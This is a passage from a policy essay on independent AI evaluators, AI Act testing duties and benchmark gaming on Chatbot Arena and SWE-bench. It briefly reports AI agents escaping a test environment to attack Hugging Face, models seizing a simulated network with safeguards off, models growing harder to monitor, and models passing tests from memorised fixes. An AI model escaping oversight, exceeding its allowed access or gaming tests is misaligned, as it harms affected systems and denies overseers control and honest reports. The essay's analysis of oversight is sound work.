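Much the same happened with AISI's next major test, published on 1 December. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of a simulated, well-defended company network in every completed run, again with their safeguards disabled. GPT-6.2 had already been on sale for two weeks when the results were published. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* quotes OpenAI's response that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the product had stricter protections. AISI had shown the findings to the prime minister, who could propose a law,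 before he said publicly that it was time to draw a clear line to keep AI under human control. The immediate practical response came from the National Cyber Security Centre, which told British organisations to reconsider their risk assessments. This was sensible advice, but it left the extra work to the possible victims rather than the developer.

### Who pays the evaluators, and who lets them in?

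AISI is a government body, but most other third-party evaluators are small nonprofits. A developer can usually decide which of them to give access and what they may publish. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post.

Evaluators who depend on companies for access have a reason to be careful about criticizing them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a legislator behind California's new laws on AI evaluators, told Jefferson Public Radio for *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want the companies to let them back in. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could effectively shop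 for the rating they wanted. She suggests that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed.

Paying evaluators from a common fund would remove their fear of losing a client, but they would still fear losing access. Even a nonprofit that funds its own work can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer invites it. To remove that fear, someone other than the developer would have to choose the evaluator, or the developer would have to commit to giving access to evaluators who had criticised it.

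Evaluators have proposed their own conditions. On 18 September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter about outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. The signatories ask companies to choose evaluators that they do not own or govern and have no other significant business with. Payment must not depend on the findings, and evaluators must keep full editorial control. Companies should also admit several organisations and let them disagree publicly, which would make it harder for a company to benefit from choosing one lenient evaluator.

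In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that the Forum's own members are independent. He describes overlapping staff and boards, funding from charities linked to effective altruism (a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk), and people who used to work for the developers. The head of one organisation was once OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, he objects that the employment check in AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He imagines an evaluator who, while still writing an evaluation, is offered a job at four times his salary by the company he is evaluating.

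Evaluators could close some of these gaps by declaring job offers and past consulting in a few lines. Other ties are harder to avoid, because many people who know how to test these systems learned to do it at the companies that build them. These ties give evaluators a motive to be lenient, but they don't show that evaluators have been. METR and Redwood did report serious flaws in OpenAI's monitoring. But they published only a summary, so the case is weak evidence that the public would hear about everything an evaluator found.

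### What has come of the promised embedded evaluators?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies host "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company for an extended period. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same and to give the evaluators access like an employee's. Both companies have since started hosting evaluators, on quite different terms.

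Anthropic began with Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two firms have run a joint business group since December 2025. This is hard to reconcile with the open letter's condition about other significant business.

The main issue in negotiations with other evaluators was who would control publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, and one who said Anthropic's position seemed to have moved by 8 October. The companies worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before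 controlled their own conclusions, though it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports and said it only removed confidential information. Another of Reuters' sources said the problem is that the same information can be both a trade secret and relevant to a model's risk.

Later in October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access close to that of its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators. Only those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's permission to publish. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Anthropic cannot block its reports and can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may tell readers what kind of material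 it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

These are the strongest terms either company has offered, but six people can read only a small part of what a large AI company produces. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that Anthropic's comparison with bank supervision weakens the company's case, because large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He still prefers having the six researchers to having none.

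OpenAI's programme had a worse start. In October the company dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, the dismissals may make other staff more reluctant to talk to evaluators, and access to staff is one of the main things an embedded evaluator gains.

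On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce will assess OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The table compares the main terms with those of METR's other assessments.

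| Assessment | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, July to August 2026 | Internal code, documents and some staff, with an escort | Broad summary only. OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions |
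| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people with access close to that of employees | Anthropic cannot block reports. METR can explain redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and staff | OpenAI can redact confidential material, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain the effect |
| Transluce at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six weeks with selected models, alignment tests and staff | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

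NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the evaluators' teams and chooses which staff those teams can talk to. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed.

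Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This offers some protection because readers would know that a gap exists, but OpenAI can still keep an awkward statement out of the report.

The more serious gap is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The blogger thezvi points this out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, while welcoming the assessments. On Bovens's definition, accountability concerns the actor's conduct, but even an excellent study of a model's behaviour may reveal little about the developer's conduct, such as whether managers ignored a warning.

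### What should a report on a test disclose?

The evaluators' own rules offer one answer. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations, and the signatories of the open letter want evaluators to disclose their methods, their findings, the nature of their access and the wider terms of the work. OpenAI takes a broadly similar position. It says companies and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, and disclose methods and conflicts of interest, while the company protects sensitive information. It had also published advice on designing such tests, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, in May 2026. All of this is voluntary, and the two sides could agree on these principles but still disagree about which information is sensitive.

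Disclosing the terms of a test is useful even when the terms are bad. METR opened its post on GPT-5.6 Sol by disclosing the non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's right of approval, then listed what OpenAI had provided. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI had anything removed, but they know it could have.

AISI disclosed its method well in its report of 1 December. It explained that the simulated company had no human defenders, that one of the usual Windows protections was off, and that a misconfigured router had let the models skip a required step. The router error weakens the result, and a tester who wanted only an impressive headline would have left it out. Because AISI disclosed it, OpenAI, a rival laboratory or a sceptical official can argue about how much difference it made.

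It is less clear that making such reports compulsory would improve them. Bauer-Kahan thinks that strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing merely for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they carry out assessments only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. His warning is a reason to set the law's minimum requirements carefully. It is a weaker argument for leaving disclosure voluntary, because a company that would do only the minimum under a law could do even less without one.

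## Where do AI laws rely on test results?

The European Union's AI Act makes some testing compulsory. The Act took effect in stages from 2024, and the Digital Omnibus amended parts of it in July 2026. A company may have to print a figure from a test in a product's instructions. A test result can also put a model in a more heavily regulated class or reveal a risk that the company then has to reduce. None of the Act's provisions on testing sets a score that a system must reach on a named test.

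### High-risk systems and the accuracy figure

The Act treats an AI system as high-risk when it helps make decisions in areas such as hiring, lending or border control, or is a safety component of certain regulated products. *Article 15* requires these systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", but does not specify the level. The provider must state the system's accuracy, and the metric used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

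The metric matters as much as the figure. Suppose an employer uses a tool to screen 1,000 job applicants, 50 of whom are suitable. A tool that rejects everybody judges 950 applicants correctly, so its maker could truthfully declare 95% accuracy. An employer who knows the metric can ask how many of the 50 suitable applicants the tool found.

Article 15(2) requires the Commission, rather than companies, to "encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies", working with bodies that specialise in measurement. *Recital 74*, on the European Commission's site, is part of the Act's preamble and gives some background by referring to EU law on weighing and measuring instruments. An inspector can check a shop's scales with a one-kilogram weight, but there is no comparable standard for checking whether a hiring tool has picked suitable applicants. The nearest substitute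 is recruiters' past decisions, and a tool could match those closely while repeating the recruiters' prejudices.

The details are supposed to come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under the Act, a system that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A pass mark set by a technical committee could therefore gain legal force without a vote in the European Parliament. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) examines the legal difficulties in these provisions, partly to help the people who will write the standards and benchmarks.

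None of this binds a provider yet. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The Commission proposed a delay in 2025 partly because the standards were not ready. That is a fair reason, because without a standard each company would have decided for itself what "appropriate" meant. But the delay also means that an applicant rejected by a hiring tool in 2027 may have no declared accuracy figure to cite.

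### Which models face the strictest duties?

The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots. The strictest duties apply to those with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 51*, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which may be evaluated with "indicators and benchmarks".

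The European Commission explains that the aim of Article 51 is to capture models that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models so far. Benchmarks suit this relative threshold better than they suit most legal questions, because they were designed to compare systems. However, Article 51 doesn't name a benchmark or a harness. A model could match the leaders on one test and fall well behind on another, so somebody would have to decide which test counted.

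The Act mostly avoids this problem by relying on the amount of computation used in training. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). For a standard language model, a common estimate of the total is 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the pieces of text in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, since 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵. A developer can make this estimate before training begins, when there is no model to test.

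Computation is only a rough guide to danger, so the Act allows exceptions both above and below its computation threshold. A provider whose model is over the threshold can try to show that the model's capabilities do not create a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). That provider benefits from a low test score, so it has a reason not to try hard to draw out the model's abilities. The Commission should give a low score little weight if there is no record of how hard the testers tried.

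The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The criteria in Annex XIII include benchmarks and evaluations of capability, but also the model's size, its training data, the tools it can use and how many businesses use it. The scientific panel can prompt a designation by sending the Commission a formal alert. The panel consists of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

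Article 51 also requires the Commission to update the thresholds, and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators, when technical progress makes this necessary. The Commission can do this by delegated act, without a new law, unless the Parliament or the member states' governments block it. It could therefore write a particular benchmark into the rules fairly quickly.

### The duty to evaluate, and the Code of Practice

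*Article 55*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires the provider of a model in the systemic-risk class to evaluate it using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, or red teaming. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

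A bad result doesn't automatically keep a model off the market, but it gives the provider something to fix. If the chatbot in the earlier example belonged to this class, its provider would have to document and reduce the risk from a reply explaining how to make a nerve agent, but not from a rude poem.

The wording of Article 55 also creates a practical difficulty, because standards bodies usually need years to agree on a protocol, while the state of the art in AI testing changes within months. A provider could follow a standardised method that misses the newest dangers, or a newer method that nobody has standardised.

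The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is meant to serve until there are harmonised standards. It is voluntary and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is for systemic-risk models. A company that signs the safety and security chapter must define levels of risk, decide in advance which it will accept, evaluate the model against these criteria, and send the AI Office a report on the model. It must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

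So signatories do have a pass mark, but they set it themselves, and the AI Office can question it. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show how it does so. Signing doesn't create a legal presumption that a provider complies, because only a harmonised standard does that.

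### What can the Commission test for itself?

Under Articles 51 and 55, the Commission mostly depends on what the provider tells it. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's current text, lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The Office can do this when the information it has formally requested is not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and it can fine a provider that refuses access.

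The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the Commission stronger terms of access than most outside evaluators have negotiated. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its source code and the infrastructure that runs it. It can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can set minimum connection speeds, so that a company can't comply by providing access too slow for serious testing. It can also make the company switch off logging, so that the company can't record the test questions and train its next model on them.

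When choosing experts, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with the provider or a competitor over at least the previous twelve months. A provider can object to an expert but cannot veto one. The experts must not disclose confidential information, so the public may learn little from evaluations that inform the Commission.

The regulation also links test results to quick action. If the Commission sees an urgent risk of serious damage and has preliminary grounds to believe that a provider has broken the Act, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. AISI had no such power over Astra. An alarming test score alone would not be enough, because the Commission also has to point to a likely breach of the Act.

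| Part of the AI Act | Who runs the test? | What does the result do? | Is there a pass mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15, high-risk systems | The provider | It appears in the instructions for use | Not in the Act, though a standard could add one |
| Article 51 and Annex XIII, classification | The provider or the Commission | It helps decide whether the strictest duties apply | Only a comparison with the most advanced models |
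| Article 55, duty to evaluate | The provider, sometimes with outsiders | It identifies risks that the provider must reduce | Not in the Act. Signatories of the Code set their own |
| Article 92, Commission evaluations | The AI Office or its experts | It provides evidence of a breach or a systemic risk | No |

### What has the AI Office done since August 2026?

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, just after the summer's hacking incidents became public. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

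The first formal requests for information followed within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models in use, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, adds that providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55.

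Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed in October that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office acted because it found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. By late November the AI Office had sent more questions. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

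All of these steps are requests for information, the stage before an evaluation under Article 92. Uuk also summarises an open letter in which several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and some researchers urged EU leaders to go further, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on the providers' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to verify evaluation results. I expect that ability to matter more than the size of the fines, since the AI Office can't penalise a misleading test report unless it can tell that the report is misleading.

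### Do public benchmarks cover what the law asks about?

A provider looking for "standardised" tests might start with the best-known public benchmarks. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked each question in these benchmarks to see which of 13 capabilities and nine propensities from the Code of Practice it tests.

They began with the benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google reported for their models. They dropped tests of coding and mathematics and ended up with six benchmarks containing 194,955 questions. MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, was by far the largest. The others covered social bias, common sense, common falsehoods, tasks that models used to do poorly on, and expert-level knowledge. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the questions. On a sample of 597 questions, its agreement with human experts was 0.75 for capabilities and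 0.82 for propensities, where 1 is perfect agreement.

On average across the six benchmarks, 61.6% of the relevant questions tested a model's tendency to hallucinate, meaning to present false information as fact. Only 31 questions in the whole collection concerned offensive hacking, and 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research.

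The large counts are less informative than the zeros. The study counted almost any factual question as a test of hallucination, because a wrong answer is a false statement. MMLU therefore supplied more than 88,000 of these questions, although Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that most test hallucination only incidentally. The total also seems to include questions that no developer reports a score on. MMLU's test has 14,042 questions, but the study's count of 115,700 equals the full download, which includes 99,842 practice questions from other sources.

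The study's mapping of questions to risks has a similar weakness. It puts coverage of "harmful manipulation" at 88.2% because it counts questions about hallucination and bias as covering this risk. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, tested whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive.

A more serious objection is that the six benchmarks leave out the tests that specialists built to look for dangerous abilities. The absence of self-replication tests from a collection of exam questions doesn't show that nobody tests for self-replication. The study's own list of commonly reported benchmarks includes SecureBio, a biosecurity test that both OpenAI and Anthropic used, but it isn't among the final six. Prandi and colleagues did include Humanity's Last Exam, which none of the five companies had reported, to see whether a newer benchmark would do better. They could have included SecureBio for the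 same reason, and the count of 17 might then have been quite different.

They reply that they wanted to examine what companies publicly use as evidence, and that specialised tests by groups such as METR and Apollo are often confidential. This is a reasonable defence of the project, but not of the paper's broadest claims, such as that there are "no established methods" for detecting these abilities. Outside groups already tested for some of them, and the 2026 system cards include results on hacking and deception. The study supports the narrower conclusion that a provider can't meet its duty under Article 55 by quoting its scores on the familiar public benchmarks, however many questions they contain.

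### A benchmark made out of rules

One way to close the gap is to base the test questions on the rules themselves. AIR-Bench 2024 does this with eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China, and 16 AI company policies. It sorts everything these documents prohibit or warn against into 314 narrow categories of risk and covers them with 5,694 prompts. The score reflects how often a model refuses. Prandi and colleagues mention that scores differ considerably between models.

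The categories make AIR-Bench more useful to a compliance department than a general safety score. If a model refuses nearly every test prompt except requests for unlicensed financial advice, the company can see which category to investigate.

But passing it would not show that the company obeys the law. Most of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the provider, which has to keep technical documents, publish a summary of its training data and report serious incidents. Prompting the model cannot reveal whether the provider has done so. The benchmark also mixes different kinds of rules. A company may forbid legal content, and governments disagree about what an AI system may say, so a model could lose points for an answer that is lawful in France or gain points for refusing when French law doesn't require it. The prompts also reflect the researchers' interpretation of the rules,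 which a court might not share.

A poor score is more useful as legal evidence than a good one. If a model readily helps with something a law clearly forbids, a regulator can ask the provider why it released the model in that state.

### California, New York and Illinois

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says that California, New York and Illinois have built their laws on the most powerful models around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It defends this approach, arguing that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

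California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies mainly to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must each publish a framework that explains, among other things, what thresholds they use to decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe and how they assess models against them. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

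SB 53 requires developers to disclose test results, but it sets no pass mark and doesn't require an outside audit. A test can still have legal force, because a developer must follow its own published framework or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. For example, a developer might promise in its framework to add safeguards to any model that passes a certain hacking test. If a model passes and the developer adds none, the developer has broken the law. The same conduct might have been legal if the developer had promised less.

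New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, closely follows California's law after amendments to the version the legislature first passed. The main difference for developers is that they have 72 hours to report a safety incident in New York and usually 15 days in California.

Two other Californian bills from 2025 dealt with the people who check AI systems. As introduced, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state, and SB 813 would have let approved private bodies certify AI models. A certificate would have given the developer a defence against some lawsuits over injuries, so that version of SB 813 would have given test results more legal weight than anything in SB 53 does. It would also have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

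### Models that never go on sale

The summer's incidents exposed a gap in the EU's rules. The AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the market, but the attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Stijn Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, concludes that incidents in a controlled testing environment may fall outside the framework. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that other lawyers also dispute how far the Act reaches in such cases.

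A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico gave a broader interpretation. The official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

This would let the Commission act after an escape, but it has two weaknesses. In the Act, placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, and a company has not been supplied with anything when an agent breaks into its systems. A court might well side with the lawyers. The duty to test would also begin only when the model escapes, which is too late because Article 55 is supposed to make a provider look for dangers in advance.

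The Commission has a stronger case with some models. Article 55 covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use. If a company later sells the model it was testing, or already sells a version of it, the Commission can ask how the company assessed the risks of the testing phase. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also narrows one possible loophole. A model normally counts as being on the market when its provider puts it into service as part of the provider's own AI system. The exception for purely internal processes does not apply to systemic-risk models.

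The EU AI Act's definition of putting a system into service concerns use within the EU, so an agent used only by a company's own staff in San Francisco may not count. A company could run its most capable model internally for months, with thousands of copies writing code and doing research, before the Act clearly required it to evaluate the model.

California's SB 53 covers this situation more directly. A large developer's framework must address catastrophic risks from the internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks, normally every three months. The office receives only what the developer has chosen to assess and summarise, and the public may never see the summary. But the duty doesn't depend on a sale, so the state can learn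 about a dangerous model while it is still inside the company.

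## What happens to a benchmark once its scores matter?

When a legal duty, a sale or an investment depends on a score, the developer has a reason to raise it, and building a better model is rarely the easiest way. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed the general problem in British monetary policy in the 1970s. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) quotes his observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The shorter, better-known version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

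The short form is a little too strong. Pupils who practise on old exam papers usually learn some of the subject as well, so they partly deserve their higher marks. But nobody can tell from the mark alone how much of the improvement comes from learning the subject.

Lawmakers can't avoid the problem by keeping the measure vague, because companies need to know what a law requires of them. The machine-learning researcher Benjamin Recht argues similarly in argmin's *Benchmarking Culture* that any evaluation has to be quantitative to look fair to everybody, and that once the evaluator declares a metric, "everything becomes optimization".

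### Four ways to get a higher score

The developer of the chatbot that refused 95% of 200 harmful requests could raise that figure without making the chatbot safer. The requests might end up in its training data, along with suitable refusals. This is called contamination, and it can happen by accident because developers collect much of their training text from the web. The chatbot may then refuse those 200 requests but comply when somebody rewords them.

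A developer who knows only the style of the test's questions could still train the chatbot towards the test, using thousands of similar requests. This is ordinary safety work if the chatbot learns to refuse harmful requests in general, but if it learns to refuse only short, blunt requests in English, its score will improve much more than its behaviour.

In selective reporting, a developer might run five safety tests and publish only the best two results. Developers also have some choice about which questions to count. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks in that coding benchmark. Developers often drop tasks that don't run reliably on their own computers, which is a fair reason, but a score of 75% on 477 tasks could be between 72% and 76% on all 500.

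Finally, the developer could test many versions in private and publish only the best score. Suppose it tests twenty versions of the chatbot, each with a 95% chance of refusing any harmful request. The best of the twenty will score about 97.6% on average, which overstates the true refusal rate even though every reply and grade is genuine.

### Private attempts on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for rating competitors who haven't all played each other. A model that scores 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of their matchups. Companies advertise a high place on the site's leaderboard, and journalists report it.

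Singh and colleagues combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected 5,800 battles from the live site to find models that companies were testing under disguised names. They found 27 from Meta in the period leading up to its Llama 4 release and ten from Google. The companies learned the scores of these private variants and did not have to publish them.

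It is harder to say how much this helps. The paper's summary gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants, but the main text gives about 50 points from twenty. A small experiment on the real site is more convincing. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which operates the site, objects that the simulated gain depends on a variance the researchers chose arbitrarily, and that the confidence intervals of the two copies overlap, so the difference in their scores is ordinary noise. The first objection is fair. As for the second, a company that publishes only its best result is exploiting that noise. The intervals imply a standard error of nearly 11 points, so if the errors are independent, the better of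 two identical copies would on average score 6 points too high, and the best of 27 about 21 points too high.

More votes reduce this error. LMArena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. An 11-point gain would raise a model's share of wins against an equally strong model from 50% to less than 52%. This small advantage can still decide which model ranks first when the leaders are close.

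LMArena argues that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best one. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. On LMArena's view, a company that picks the second version has picked the better model, but "better" here means that Arena's voters preferred it. In an April 2025 statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena itself complained that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised for human preference. The site then added the version that Meta had actually released.

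The paper also contains evidence of training towards the test. Companies that serve their own models receive the prompts visitors send to those models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) shared less than a third. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks.

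LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, so the result is not evidence about human votes. Singh and colleagues point to a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and human votes. That is reassuring for ordinary models, but the correlation may well break down once a developer trains a model for one of the tests, which is Goodhart's original point. Several of the researchers disclosed that they had submitted models to the leaderboard for their employer, Cohere, which gave them a stake in the dispute.

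The site, now called Arena, has since changed some of its rules. Singh and colleagues found that it had quietly stopped showing 205 models to voters while officially listing only 47 as retired, and LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised a public list of retired models from June 2025. Arena's April 2026 rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, require a company that gives its model an early release on the site to confirm in writing that it will release the same model to the public. The score of a model tested anonymously is preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version.

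The fresh votes should remove most of the luck. But the researchers had also asked for a limit on private variants, such as three at a time, and for permanent publication of every score. The rules include neither, and a company can still withdraw a variant that scores badly.

### The two SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair real software. Its first version, from 2023, took problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the code from before a programmer fixed it, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests then check whether the fix works and whether it has broken anything else.

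Some of those tests were unfair, so OpenAI had experts review 1,699 problems, with three experts on each, and kept 500. It published them as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. The announcement, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), linked the work to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in which a model's ability to complete software tasks on its own was a key part of the "Medium" level of risk from autonomous models. Developers also quoted their scores at product launches, so the same score could help sell a model and inform a decision about its safety.

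By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the questions were at fault, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that they found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. In one, the tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

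OpenAI audited 138 problems that had given a model trouble, so the 59.4% it found faulty amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. There may be more faulty problems among the 362 that nobody audited. If those 82 were impossible to solve fairly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The record was already 80.9%, which left little room for improvement without passing faulty tests.

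OpenAI also found contamination. It used GPT-5 to probe three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original programmer's fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one task's description and fix when given only the task's ID number.

The faulty tests made this memory more useful, because they lowered the scores of models that solved a problem in an unexpected way, while a model that remembered the original fix could pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model referred to a parameter that the tests required but the description did not, and correctly recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

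The audit is good evidence that scores near the top had stopped tracking ability. It shows the size of the distortion less clearly, because OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination had added to any model's score. OpenAI had an interest in the benchmark's reputation because it both curated the benchmark and competed on it, but it published evidence against its own model, with examples that others can check.

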